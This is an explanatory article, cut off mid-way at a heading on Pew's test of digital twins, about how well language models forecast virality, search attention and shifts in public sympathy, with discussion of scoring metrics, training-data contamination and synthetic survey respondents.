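# Can language models forecast mass attention and shifts in public sympathy?

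## What is forecast and how forecasts are scored

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. In much of that text, people say what they like, fear and resent, so researchers, pollsters and campaigns have begun using the models to predict which posts will spread, what a survey would find, and whose side people will take after a scandal or a war. This work draws on survey research and the study of forecasting. It also bears on the debate about manipulation, because anyone who can predict how people will react to a message can choose the message that gets the reaction they want.

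Cost is part of the reason for interest in forecasting public opinion with language models. Response rates to American telephone surveys fell from over 35% in the 1990s to 6% in 2018 (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, 2026). Asking a model costs a trivial fraction of what it costs to ask people (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, 2026). But opinion usually changes little from month to month, so anyone with last month's poll can often predict this month's figure to within a point or two without any insight into the public. An accurate forecast may therefore prove very little, and how much it proves depends largely on exactly what researchers asked the model to predict and how they scored the answer.

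### Attention, opinion, sympathy and sentiment

Mass attention means how many people look at, share or search for something. Researchers measure it by counting actions such as views, reshares and searches. The counts are often relative. Google Trends, for example, divides the searches for a topic by all searches in the same place and period, then rescales the result to run from 0 to 100. A topic's score can therefore fall even if just as many people search for it, because searches for everything else have grown. Google also warns that a spike doesn't mean a topic is popular, only that many people searched for it for some reason.

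Search counts measure how much attention a politician gets but not whether it is sympathetic, because dislike can also lead people to search. Puschmann et al. (2025), in *How affect shapes online information seeking about political actors*, combined browser tracking with survey answers from 1,863 Germans and found that both sympathy and antipathy towards a politician predicted searching for that politician.

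Public opinion is the spread of answers that a population gives to a survey question. Public sympathy is the narrower matter of which person, group or side the public favours. Pollsters usually measure it by asking whether people view someone favourably or whose side they take, and these two questions can give different results. In Gallup's *Israelis No Longer Ahead in Americans' Middle East Sympathies* (2026), 41% of Americans sympathised more with the Palestinians and 36% more with the Israelis. A year earlier, the Israelis had led by 46% to 33%. In the same 2026 poll, however, more Americans viewed Israel favourably (46%) than the Palestinian Territories (37%). Support for an independent Palestinian state was 57%, compared with 55% the year before, so whether there was a large shift to forecast that year depends on the question chosen.

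Sentiment is the positive or negative tone of what people write. Researchers have gathered it from social media for more than a decade as a substitute for polling, a practice Gong and colleagues call "listening". Listening covers only people who post, and someone who posts fifty times can count fifty times as much as someone who posts once.

Public attention to a scandal can surge while sympathy for the politician involved barely changes. In July 2025 the US Justice Department and the FBI effectively closed their investigation into the dead sex offender Jeffrey Epstein without releasing new files. Google searches for his name ran 1,200% above the previous week's, according to the CNN analyst Harry Enten in The Daily Beast's *CNN Data Guru Says Trump's 'Massive' Epstein Story Refuses to Go Away*. In Quinnipiac University's *63% of Voters Disapprove of the Trump Administration's Handling* (2025),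 only 17% of voters approved of how the administration had dealt with the files. But 40% approved of President Trump's job performance and 54% disapproved, which the pollsters described as "largely unchanged" from late June.

Trump's net approval fell from −1.8 on 7 June to −5.5, with 45.6% approving and 51.1% disapproving, according to the polling average in RealClearPolling's *Trump Approval Drops During Ongoing Epstein Controversy*. That period began a month before the files were in the news. By August attention had faded too, with searches down 89% in three weeks, as Enten said in Mediaite's *'Total Dud!' CNN's Harry Enten Reveals 'Nothingburger' Epstein Story Didn't Hurt Trump*.

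Trump's favourability also barely moved after a jury found him guilty of 34 felonies in 2024. A Marquette Law Poll (2024) put it at 41% in June, the same as in May, although a majority of the same respondents thought him guilty. Ipsos' *Trump guilty verdict makes minimal impact on public opinion* (2024) put it at 31%, against 29% in March. The political scientist Brandon Rottinghaus, in WAMC's *What does it mean if political scandals matter less?* (2026), attributes politicians' survival of scandals to polarisation, party loyalty and distrust of the media. Some don't survive, though, and the same article names two members of Congress whom scandal forced out in April 2026. A forecaster who always predicts "no effect" will usually be right, but will miss these exceptions, which are the cases people want to know about.

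### Level, shift and "what if"

"Predicting public opinion" can mean three different tasks. One is to estimate the level of opinion on a given date. Models can do this tolerably well from general knowledge about a country, because countries differ a lot and change slowly. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), models estimated how willing people in 125 countries think their compatriots are to contribute money against climate change. Anthropic's model Claude was off by about 5 percentage points on average when the prompt included survey data on people's own willingness, and by 7 to 8 points when it included only the country's name.

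Forecasting a shift, meaning a change in attention or opinion between two dates, is harder than forecasting a level, and knowing the level does little to help predict the shift. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested both abilities. They asked four recent models to describe the values of 40 countries in the years of past World Values Surveys, a long-running international study, and plotted the answers on a two-dimensional map of cultures. The models placed countries close to their latest surveyed positions. But for the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the median movement in the models' answers was between 45% and 68% of the real movement, depending on the model. Six countries had reversed course, and the four models reproduced the reversal in only four of 24 cases. Future shifts are unlikely to be easier to predict, since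 these were past shifts in a survey whose results are public.

Shifts in sympathy are also hard to detect. JNS's *Americans more sympathetic to Palestinians than Israelis for first time* (2026) reports that Gallup surveyed 1,001 adults, with a margin of error of plus or minus 6 points. The margin on a difference between two such polls is about 1.4 times as wide, or 8.5 points. The ten-point fall in sympathy for Israelis exceeds that margin, but the eight-point gain for Palestinians, taken alone, does not. If a model fails to forecast a two-point move between two polls of this size, the move may be only noise.

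The remaining task is to predict how opinion or attention would differ if a message went out or an event occurred. This difference is called a treatment effect. For a message, it is the difference between people who see it and similar people who do not. If 52% of people who saw an advertisement support a policy, compared with 48% of similar people who did not see it, the effect is 4 points. A model can predict the effect well and the levels of support badly, or the reverse. One that predicts 62% and 58% is ten points too high for both groups but exactly right about the effect, while one that predicts 50% for both is only two points off for each group but predicts no effect.

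Only this last ability bears directly on manipulation. A would-be manipulator can learn from a level where people stand, and from a forecast shift where they are heading anyway. But to choose between ten drafts of a message, he needs to know which one will move people, and how far.

### Ways of using a model

The simplest way to get a forecast from a model is to ask for the number. Parikh and colleagues studied prompts for predicting how voters would answer an exit-poll question about a candidate. The model had to give a percentage for each of three responses, "Favorable", "Unfavorable" and "Omit". On 23 September 2024, one model predicted 42% "Favorable", 51% "Unfavorable" and 7% "Omit" for Kamala Harris.

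Silicon sampling instead imitates a survey. The researcher has the model answer in the role of many invented or described people, such as a 45-year-old Republican woman from Ohio, and adds up the answers. A synthetic respondent based on detailed data about one real person is usually called a digital twin. Gong and colleagues compared silicon sampling with asking the model directly for the distribution of answers, using 84 policy questions, twenty demographic groups and GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Asking directly came closer to the real survey in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group. The personas' answers varied far less than those of real people in the same group. For example, twenty answers from "a conservative white man" were nearly alike.

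Simulated personas can also change their answers too often. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), real respondents answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, and moved to the other side of the scale in 8.1% of cases. Personas built by several standard methods on the model Qwen did so in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases. These changes may cancel out in the total, so a forecast of the overall level of opinion may still be accurate. But anyone who uses the personas to study which people change their minds will find changes that real people did not make. A new method in the same paper lowered the rate to 7.4%, so the problem can be fixed.

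In an agent simulation, the characters also affect one another. Many model-driven agents read, post and reply over simulated time, and the researcher tracks what spreads among them and where their views end up. This is the natural design for forecasting attention, because people share what others have shared. But it requires assumptions about who sees whose posts and how often that a direct question does not need.

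All these methods can use a model as its developer released it, or a researcher can fine-tune it first, which means training it further on past examples of what it will forecast, such as old survey answers or old posts with their share counts. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier studies in which fine-tuning on survey data brought predicted answers closer to those of real groups. A test on more survey answers from the same years cannot show whether this gain carries over to a shift unlike any in the training data.

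### Scores

Suppose a politician's support over five months runs 44, 44, 43, 38, 38. The simplest forecast, called the persistence baseline, repeats the last poll, and any forecast of a shift must beat it. We can compare this baseline with a hypothetical forecaster who expects a drop but is vague about the timing.

| Month | Actual support | Repeat the last poll | Miss | Rival's forecast | Miss |
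|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 | 44 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| 3 | 43 | 44 | 1 | 42 | 1 |
| 4 | 38 | 43 | 5 | 40 | 2 |
| 5 | 38 | 38 | 0 | 40 | 2 |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of a forecast's misses, regardless of direction. Repeating the last poll has an MAE of (0 + 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 1.5 points, which is small even though the method gives no warning of the drop from 43 to 38, the one shift that matters in the series. The rival's MAE is 1.75. Dividing a forecast's MAE by that of a simple baseline gives the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), and a value below 1 means the forecast beats the baseline. The rival's MASE is 1.75 / 1.5, or about 1.17, so it does worse than repeating the last poll.

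The ranking reverses under root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared miss. Because misses are squared, a single miss of 5 counts as much as twenty-five misses of 1. The baseline's RMSE is √(26/4), about 2.5 points, and the rival's is √(13/4), about 1.8. Neither measure is right in general. The choice matters even more for attention, because one song may have ten thousand times the plays of another, and an RMSE on raw counts then depends almost entirely on the few hits.

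Directional accuracy is the share of cases in which the forecast gets the direction of change right. A published figure means little unless the reader knows how the researchers treated months with no change. In this example, the baseline is right in months 2 and 5, when support stayed flat. The rival is right in months 3 and 4, when support fell, but wrongly predicts movement in the other two. Both score 50% if all four months count. If the flat months are excluded, the rival scores 100% and the baseline 0%.

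The Brier score is the usual measure for forecasts stated as probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

Average scores can be misleading when events are rare. If support collapses in one month out of twenty, a forecaster who says "5%" every month averages 0.0475 without ever foreseeing a collapse. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) consider a set of questions in which half are coin tosses and half are events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the coin tosses averages about 0.125. Another, who has no special insight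 into the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses, gets the better average, about 0.10. The first forecaster is more useful to anyone interested in sudden shifts, but the average alone doesn't show this.

### Contamination

These scores measure forecasting skill only if the forecaster didn't already know the answer. A language model learns from text up to some date, called its training cutoff. If that text reveals the outcome, the test has a problem called contamination. In principle, researchers can avoid this with an out-of-sample test, which uses only outcomes that could not have influenced the forecaster. For a language model, these are ideally outcomes that don't yet exist when it makes the forecast. Waiting for them takes months, so researchers often run a backtest instead, in which they ask the model to forecast from a past date what happened next.

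Backtests overstate a model's forecasting skill in several ways. The most obvious is that the model may recall the outcome from its training data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, found that telling models to use only older knowledge removed just 48% of this advantage. Search tools also leak later information, even with a date limit. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, an association created by the later pandemic. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose a backtest run in 2025 includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. The answer must be no, because a yes could not have been confirmed before 2026.

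Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort a model's score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leaked knowledge as a pull on the forecast towards the true outcome. Suppose an event happened, and a forecaster without leaked knowledge would have given it a 40% chance, for a Brier score of 0.36. A partial memory that pulls the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, lowers the score to 0.09. Full knowledge would lower it to 0, so half the leaked signal produces three quarters of the undeserved improvement.

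On the same model, the inflation is largest for outcomes that surprised people at the time and then received heavy press coverage, which fairly describes sudden shifts in mass attention or public sympathy. Contamination therefore distorts scores most on the cases that would otherwise distinguish a real forecaster from the persistence baseline. Zhang and Stadie show that comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff does not reliably reveal the problem either, because even without contamination a model can be expected to know more about the months just before its cutoff than about those long after.

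The most common remedy is to test a model only on outcomes after its training cutoff. Developers' stated cutoffs are approximate, so Paleka and colleagues advise leaving a gap of a few months or counting from the model's release date. This method leaves fewer usable questions with each new model, and a fair comparison of several models can use only events after the latest of their cutoffs.

A stricter remedy is to fix dated forecasts in advance and wait for the outcomes. This removes recall, leaky searches and loaded questions, and if researchers publish the forecasts beforehand, they cannot later pick the run that came out best. But it does not show where the skill came from. A model with web access can read the latest polls or the prices on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so that the price reads as a probability. Copying the price is a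 sensible way to forecast, but it adds nothing to what the traders knew, so Paleka and colleagues want benchmarks to measure how much a model improves on the crowd's forecasts.

Researchers who cannot wait for new events to unfold can disguise past ones. *SocietyBench* (2026) does this by replacing names and shifting dates. The method works only if the model does not recognise the original events.

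## Predicting which songs and posts will spread

Researchers tried to forecast views, downloads and reshares long before language models could attempt it. Their results provide a baseline for judging any new forecaster. They also suggest that a song's or post's popularity depends partly on who happens to find it first, and that this part can't be predicted from the song or post itself, however well a forecaster understands it.

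### The same songs in eight worlds

The clearest evidence comes from Music Lab, an artificial music market. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants chose songs to listen to, rated each from one to five stars, and could then download it. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs, while the rest also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song.

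The researchers ran eight parallel copies of the market with visible download counts. These "worlds" all started with the same songs and no downloads. The researchers assigned each new arrival to a world at random, so every world drew on the same population, and showed people only the counts from their own world. If a song did well in one world and badly in another, neither the song nor the public's tastes could explain the difference.

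They ran the procedure twice. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, shuffled for each participant. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made the crowd's choices much harder to ignore.

Salganik and colleagues measured inequality by calculating the Gini coefficient of the songs' market shares, where a song's market share is its share of all downloads in its world. The coefficient is 0 if all songs have equal shares and approaches 1 as one song takes all the downloads. To measure unpredictability, they averaged the differences in a song's market share across all pairs of worlds, then averaged the results over all 48 songs. For example, if a song took 1%, 1%, 2% and 8% of downloads in four worlds, the six pairs would differ by 0, 1, 1, 7, 7 and 6 percentage points, or 3.7 on average. That is large compared with the average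 song's market share of about 2%.

Some difference would appear even if nobody influenced anybody, because different people took part. So the researchers also randomly split the participants who saw no counts into two halves, compared the songs' shares between the halves, and repeated this 1,000 times.

In both experiments, all eight worlds with visible counts were more unequal than the market without them, and songs' shares differed more between worlds than between the random halves. Both effects were larger in the second experiment. Salganik and colleagues used a song's popularity among people who saw no counts as a measure of its quality. By this measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs had the least predictable market shares, because a good song might do fairly well or dominate the market, while middling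 songs had the least predictable ranks.

The likely mechanism is that a few early downloads, partly due to chance, attract later listeners, whose downloads attract more. A follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested this by inverting the songs' displayed popularity, so that unpopular songs seemed to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion did not hold for the market as a whole.

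This limits how accurate any forecast made in advance can be. Take the song with shares of 1%, 1%, 2% and 8%. Someone who knew everything about the song, even its average share over many worlds, could do no better than to predict that average, 3%, each time. The misses would be 2, 2, 1 and 5 points, for an average squared miss of 8.5. Suppose every song's share varied this much from world to world, and someone who knew nothing about the songs had an average squared miss of 17 by always predicting the overall average. Perfect knowledge of the songs would then remove only half of the error.

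Statisticians call the proportion removed R². It is 0 for a forecast no better than always predicting the average, and 1 for a perfect forecast. In this invented example, no forecaster could score above 0.5 without seeing what happened after the songs came out.

Music Lab shows that such a ceiling can exist, but not how high it is for songs and posts outside the experiment. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to it, and that would lower the ceiling. But by choosing unknown bands, they also removed the information that real forecasters find most useful, which is how well each artist's last record sold.

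### Before posting and after the first reshares

Nobody can rerun history on a real platform, but platforms record millions of attempts to spread something. Nearly all these attempts fail, so a forecaster who always predicts failure will score well.

Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, found a way round this. They studied cascades, chains of reshares that each start from one post, and asked whether a cascade that had reached a given size would grow beyond the median final size for cascades that got that far. By definition half do, so guessing is right 50% of the time. On Facebook, this amounted to asking whether a cascade would roughly double. Among cascades that have reached k reshares, the proportion that reach at least x is about (k/x)^(α−1), where α describes how quickly large cascades become rare. This proportion is one half when x = 2^(1/(α−1)) × k,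 and α was about 2 on Facebook, so the median final size was about 2k.

Their data covered 150,572 public photos that people and organisations uploaded in June 2013 and that others reshared at least five times. After five reshares, a simple statistical model could predict with 79.5% accuracy whether a photo would reach ten. The speed of the first reshares and views alone gave 78.0% accuracy, compared with 63.7% for facts about the original poster and 55.8% for the photo and its caption. Counts of positive, negative and social words in the captions did no better than chance.

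Cheng and colleagues also found 983 groups of identical photos uploaded by different accounts. Within a group, typically one or a few uploads spread widely and the rest hardly at all. They tried to pick which of ten uploads of the same photo would spread most, a test in which the photo's content could not help them. Using the beginning of each cascade, they were right 49.7% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

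These forecasts are about posts that have already begun to spread. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) argued that such "peeking" answers a different question from the one most people have in mind. A peeking forecast amounts to "X will succeed tomorrow because it is successful today", which doesn't help anyone make a successful X. The team, including Duncan Watts, who also co-wrote the Music Lab study, set out to measure how much of a post's success is predictable beforehand.

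One study collected 852 million tweets from February 2015 with links to 100 popular English-language sites, trained its models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last. Facts about the content, such as its site, subject and posting time, explained almost none of the variation in how widely tweets spread. Even with the past success of the same link added, R² stayed well below 0.05. Basic facts about the account, such as its number of followers, brought R² close to 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets the account's earlier tweets had received raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 among the 183 million tweets with complete data. The account's past success alone did almost as well as everything together, and adding facts about the content to it made no appreciable difference.

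Predicting how far a post will spread is easier after the first reshares because they already reflect some of the luck. Suppose two people post the same joke, and within ten minutes an account with a million followers shares one of them. Anyone can now see which post is likely to spread further, but no one could have known before they were posted. The early audience's reaction is also a more reliable guide to how funny the joke is than an outsider's opinion. And if the task is to predict the final number of reshares, the early ones already count toward it. Cheng and colleagues avoided this last advantage by asking whether the number of reshares would double.

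In *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction*, Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a specialised neural network to forecast the final number of posts in a discussion thread, first from the opening post and its context and then after observing the thread for a while. The forecasts improved steeply with observation. They used the logarithm of thread size so that a few enormous threads would not dominate the score. The table gives R² for Bluesky and three Reddit communities.

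| Threads from | Opening post only | After a first look | After a longer look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.21 | 0.32 (2 minutes) | 0.55 (20 minutes) |
| r/AMA | 0.12 | 0.33 (15 minutes) | 0.62 (60 minutes) |
| r/Gaming | 0.13 | 0.37 (20 minutes) | 0.69 (90 minutes) |
| r/Futurology | 0.14 | 0.36 (30 minutes) | 0.75 (180 minutes) |

Replies that had already been posted account for only a small part of this. After three hours, threads on r/Futurology had about 16% of the posts they would eventually receive. Sahu and colleagues excluded threads that had already ended, so the sets of threads differ slightly between columns, but not by enough to explain the pattern.

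Forecasts made before posting can help manipulators even when their R² is low. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier Twitter study in which the model explained only about a third of the variation between individual cascades, but its predictions were almost exactly right on average. Among posts for which the model predicted twenty retweets, some got none and some got hundreds, but the mean was close to twenty. Someone who publishes ten thousand posts can therefore rely on such forecasts, though someone who publishes only one can't. A high-volume publisher can also put out many drafts, watch for ten minutes and promote whichever is spreading, which requires only the easier task of predicting from early spread.

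### What language models add

The content measures in these older studies were crude. Martin and colleagues used a link's subject area and a few words of its title. Cheng and colleagues recorded whether a photo showed food or contained text. A language model can process the post itself, interpret its jokes and identify the celebrities it mentions, so it might detect a signal in the content that earlier methods missed.

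A good score shows this only if the comparison includes the author's reach and the posting time. Otherwise, a model may score well by guessing from a post's style that it comes from a famous account. The test posts should also be later than the training posts. *The future is different* (2022) tested language models trained to predict how many comments Reddit posts would get. On posts from the same period as the training data, their R² scores were 20% to 30% higher than those of rival methods. They failed on later posts because they had learned what was popular during the training period, and discussion had since shifted.

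*Forecasting the Buzz* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the better tests. It used 7,532 hashtags that trended on the Chinese platform Weibo between September and November 2024, with the first 80% by date for training and the rest for testing. The task was to predict the logarithm of each hashtag's view count from its text and posting time. Language models that were given a few examples and prompted for the number directly did little better than chance. The rank correlation between predicted and actual views, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for a random one, was 0.08 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.07 for its reasoning model o3-mini. A random forest, a standard statistical method that averages many decision trees, reached 0.30.

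But written assessments from some of the models improved the random forest's predictions. Xu and colleagues asked the models to write a short assessment of each hashtag's topic, likely audience and timing, and gave this text to the random forest along with the hashtag. The correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.39 with o3-mini's assessments and to 0.36 with GPT-4o's, but fell slightly with those of a small Llama model. Most of the improvement came from the remarks on topic and audience. Remarks on timing added little, since the random forest already had the posting time.

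The gain looks real but is small in practice. The typical forecast was off by a factor of about 2.3 without o3-mini's help and about 2.2 with it. Contamination probably doesn't explain the gain. This version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024, before any of the hashtags trended. The o3-mini version came out afterwards, but its direct guesses would have been much better if it had memorised the view counts. A bigger limitation is the lack of information about who started each hashtag. Some of what o3-mini wrote about a singer's fans may just be an indirect measure of how many fans the singer has. Every hashtag in the set had also already trended, so the test involved ranking successes, not telling them from failures.

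If general knowledge of the world improves predictions, knowing what the public is interested in this week should improve them more. *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals* (Somvanshi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 788,873 posts from ten Reddit communities between 2021 and 2023. It counted a post as viral if it was in the top tenth of its community and had a score of at least 100. The network used a small language model to convert each post into numbers, along with the titles of Wikipedia articles whose readership had jumped in the preceding seven days.

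The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high if viral posts come near the top of the model's ranking. A random ranking would score about 0.10. With only the post's text, community and posting time, the model scored 0.343. Adding the year raised this to 0.355, and then adding the Wikipedia trends raised it to 0.358. The last gain is so small that the margins of error overlap.

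Even the effect of the year would not help a real forecaster, because Somvanshi and colleagues divided the posts at random, not by date. The network could learn from some 2023 posts how generous Reddit's voters were that year and apply this to other posts from that year. They split the posts this way because they wanted to know whether viral posts match current interests, not whether anyone could have forecast them. They also had no information about who wrote the posts. The full model is still useful as a filter. At the cut-off they chose, it found 53% of the viral posts, and 32% of the posts it flagged were viral, about three times the rate among posts in general.

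*Reddit-V* (El-amrany, Brust and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 27,587 Reddit posts with images, of which 3,497 count as viral because they were in the top fifth for both upvotes and comments. The researchers gave eight small open models, none of them trained on the task, the title and some facts about each post and asked them to label it "viral" or "non-viral". The models' balanced F1 scores, which combine how many viral posts a model finds with how often it is right, were between 0.33 and 0.40. Two models that could also use the images scored 0.44 and 0.48 after fine-tuning on other posts from the set.

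El-amrany and colleagues conclude that images and training help, but none of the eight models seems to have beaten a trivial rule. None was right more than half the time, while answering "non-viral" to every post in the collection would be right 87% of the time. If the researchers scored the models on equal numbers of viral and non-viral posts, random guessing would still be right about 50% of the time. With equal numbers, a model that gives the same answer to every post gets a balanced F1 of exactly 0.333, and two of the models got that score. The models did this poorly even though the prompt included each post's upvotes in the first hour. These results are good evidence about small models with a bare prompt, but very weak evidence about whether virality is predictable.

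Sahu and colleagues also tested three language models on their benchmark: GPT-4o-mini and two small open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12b. Given only the opening post of an r/Futurology thread, all three predicted the thread's size less accurately than always guessing the average would have. The specialised network's mean squared error on the logarithm of thread size was 2.4, and its R² implies that always guessing the average would have given about 2.7. The language models' errors were between 8.4 and 9.2 with no examples, and between 3.2 and 3.9 with four similar threads as examples. Fine-tuning the two open models gave errors of 4.1 and 4.9.

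After three hours of replies, the best language model tested had an implied R² of about 0.40, compared with about 0.69 for the specialised network with the same limit on the number of replies in its input.

The comparison puts the language models at a disadvantage. Their prompts contained the text, the times and the replies, but not the author's follower count, which the specialised network did have. Prompts without examples also gave a model no information about how long threads in that community usually get, so it might rank them sensibly and still get every number wrong. Follower counts seem to matter a great deal. For likes on Bluesky, the specialised network explained half of the variation from the opening post and its context, while a rival network that had the text and its timing, but no follower count, explained 2%. The two networks also differ in other ways, but the gap between them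 was much smaller on Reddit, where people mostly follow communities rather than authors.

When Sahu and colleagues also removed the text from their network, its error on two Reddit communities rose by 16.5% for likes and about 3.5% for thread length. What a post says seems to affect whether people approve of it more than how many join in. This is a small piece of evidence that content may be more useful for forecasting sympathy than attention. However, the network's threads were not in date order, so some of the effect may come from the network having learned what Reddit users liked at the time.

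Kayal, Mettes and colleagues (2025) report a much more favourable result in *Large Language Models Are Natural Video Popularity Predictors*. They argue that popularity depends on cultural context that the usual data leave out and language models can supply. Combining a language model's judgement of videos with a neural network's gave them 85.5% accuracy. That is far above anything in the Reddit tests, but accuracy depends heavily on where researchers draw the line between popular and unpopular. Cheng and colleagues raised theirs from 79.5% to 92.6% just by leaving out the middle half of the photos. The 85.5% figure therefore can't be compared with an R² of 0.48, and it doesn't show that the older limit no longer holds.

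Of these studies, only the hashtag study both split its data by date and found a clear gain from a language model, and it had no information about authors. None of the studies measured how much a language model could improve a forecast based on an account's past success, the strongest predictor in the Twitter data. None used a model close to the best of 2026.

Headline tests would isolate the effect of content better than comparing different songs or posts. In an A/B test, a publisher shows the same article under two headlines during the same period and randomly assigns each reader to one of them. The author, subject and hour are the same for both, so a difference in clicks that is too large to be chance must come from the wording. A model that picks the winner has predicted the causal effect of that wording. The American site Upworthy ran thousands of these tests in the 2010s. Its archive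 is public, so a model may have seen the results in training, and a convincing test would need headlines that no one has yet compared.

Even a model that always picked the better headline could not predict how far the article would spread. The wording affects what fraction of people click on the headline when they see it, but the number who see it depends on the publisher, the platform and who shares the article.

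### What platforms can see

The companies that run social networks are better placed than any of these forecasters. They know which posts each user has lingered over, liked or hidden, and use this to predict how the user will respond to the next one. X, formerly Twitter, published much of its ranking code in 2023. The code scores posts by the predicted chances that a user will like, repost or reply to them, among other actions. But X did not release the private behavioural data that outsiders would need to check how accurate these predictions are.

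The Facebook study gives a rough idea of how much private data can improve predictions. Two of the researchers worked at the company, so they could see how many people had viewed a photo, which outsiders can't, as well as how many had reshared it. The rate at which people viewed the original photo alone predicted doubling with 72% accuracy, much better than everything the researchers knew about the photo itself. Photos that needed fewer views to collect their reshares also tended to spread further.

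A platform may predict individual users' behavior well and still be unable to predict how far a post will spread. It may estimate correctly that each of a million users has a 1% chance of sharing a post, without knowing who will share it first or how many followers those people will reach. Platforms also have an advantage unrelated to foresight, because they decide who sees what. If a feed gives more room to posts that its model predicts will do well, those posts will do better, and the model will look more accurate than it would if its predictions didn't affect the feed.

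This makes a platform's own accuracy figures hard to interpret, even when it publishes them. It may also make prediction harder for everyone else. In Music Lab, listing the songs in order of popularity made the outcomes more unequal and less predictable.

### Weak models or an unpredictable world

The results of Martin and colleagues may partly reflect the limits of 2016 methods. Their R² of 0.48 improved on the 0.34 of the earlier Twitter study, which they attributed to more information and better models. Content scored near zero, but they measured it with methods that captured little of the text's meaning. They also accepted that better data or a different kind of model might do better one day. They argued that most of the remaining variation is luck because one crude number, the account's past success, predicted almost as well as everything else they tried. But that would also happen if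 their other measures captured content poorly.

To estimate the limit of prediction more directly, Martin and colleagues simulated posts spreading through an artificial network of 7 million users. Each user who received a post passed it to each neighbour with a fixed probability. Because the researchers knew everything about the network and the posts, they could calculate the best possible forecast. It was much more accurate than any real forecast had been, but only when all posts were about equally contagious and the forecaster knew exactly how contagious they were. Slight differences in contagiousness, or small errors in estimating it, lowered the limit substantially. Martin and colleagues conclude that the realistic limit is not far above the accuracy they had already achieved.

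The simulation's weakness is that the researchers built in the luck by making each user's decision to pass on a post random. Real people have reasons for sharing things, and a model with enough information about each person might predict some of those decisions. The simulation therefore shows how quickly small uncertainties add up, but not how much uncertainty is unavoidable.

Music Lab is better evidence against the optimist because it doesn't depend on anyone's model. The same songs ended up with different shares of downloads in different worlds. A forecaster who understood every song perfectly would still have had to give the same forecast for all eight worlds. To do better, they would have needed to know who would arrive in which world, in what order and in what mood, which nobody knows in advance.

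A better language model could exceed the limit that Martin and colleagues found on Twitter, because that limit is only the best result so far. But even a model that understood music better than any critic would not reduce the differences in how popular the same song became in worlds that started out identical.

To challenge the Twitter limit convincingly, researchers would have to fix their forecasts before posting, use posts later than the model's release, and keep the failures in the results. They would then compare the model's forecasts with ones based on the account's past success, its followers and the time of day. An R² well above 0.48 on similar data would show that the old figure was too pessimistic. A large improvement from the text alone, for the same account at the same hour, would be more important, because an author can change the text. Researchers could also measure the remaining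 luck directly by having many similar accounts post the same thing and measuring how much the results vary.

Sahu and colleagues tried training a single network on all their communities together, instead of one for each. On r/Futurology threads, this reduced the error of predictions from the opening post alone from 2.36 to 1.25. If the test threads were the same, that implies R² rose from 0.14 to about 0.54. On Bluesky, the same change brought hardly any improvement. A jump as large as the one on r/Futurology could mean that people's reactions on Reddit are far more regular than earlier work suggested, or that the network had learned something about the test threads from their later stages. A rerun on threads from after the training period, with no thread in both the training and the test data at any stage of its growth, would show which explanation is right.

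## Synthetic respondents against real polls

Polls ought to be easier for a language model to predict than song downloads, because people mostly answer polls alone. A song's success depends partly on who hears it first, but that kind of luck largely averages out in a poll.

Early tests of silicon sampling were encouraging. According to *Synthetic respondents*, an online guide to the method, Argyle and colleagues coined the term in 2023, and their synthetic voters chose candidates much as real ones had. Verasight, an American survey company, describes a 2024 study by Yu and colleagues in which simulated voters picked the winner of the 2020 presidential election. The simulated state results correlated with the real ones at above 0.9. But the real results had been public for years, so the model may have been repeating them from its training data.

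In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo adopt personas and rate its feelings towards social and political groups, then compared the ratings with those in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The overall averages closely matched, but the synthetic answers varied less than the real ones and changed with small changes in the prompt's wording. The same prompt also gave different results over three months. A fall in a politician's synthetic approval could therefore reflect either a shift in public opinion or a change OpenAI made to ChatGPT.

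Companies sell synthetic polls anyway. *AI polls are fake polls* reports that one of them, Aaru, recently reached a valuation of $1 billion. It also describes an Axios article that presented an Aaru result as what "a majority of people" think of their doctors and nurses.

### Pew's test of digital twins

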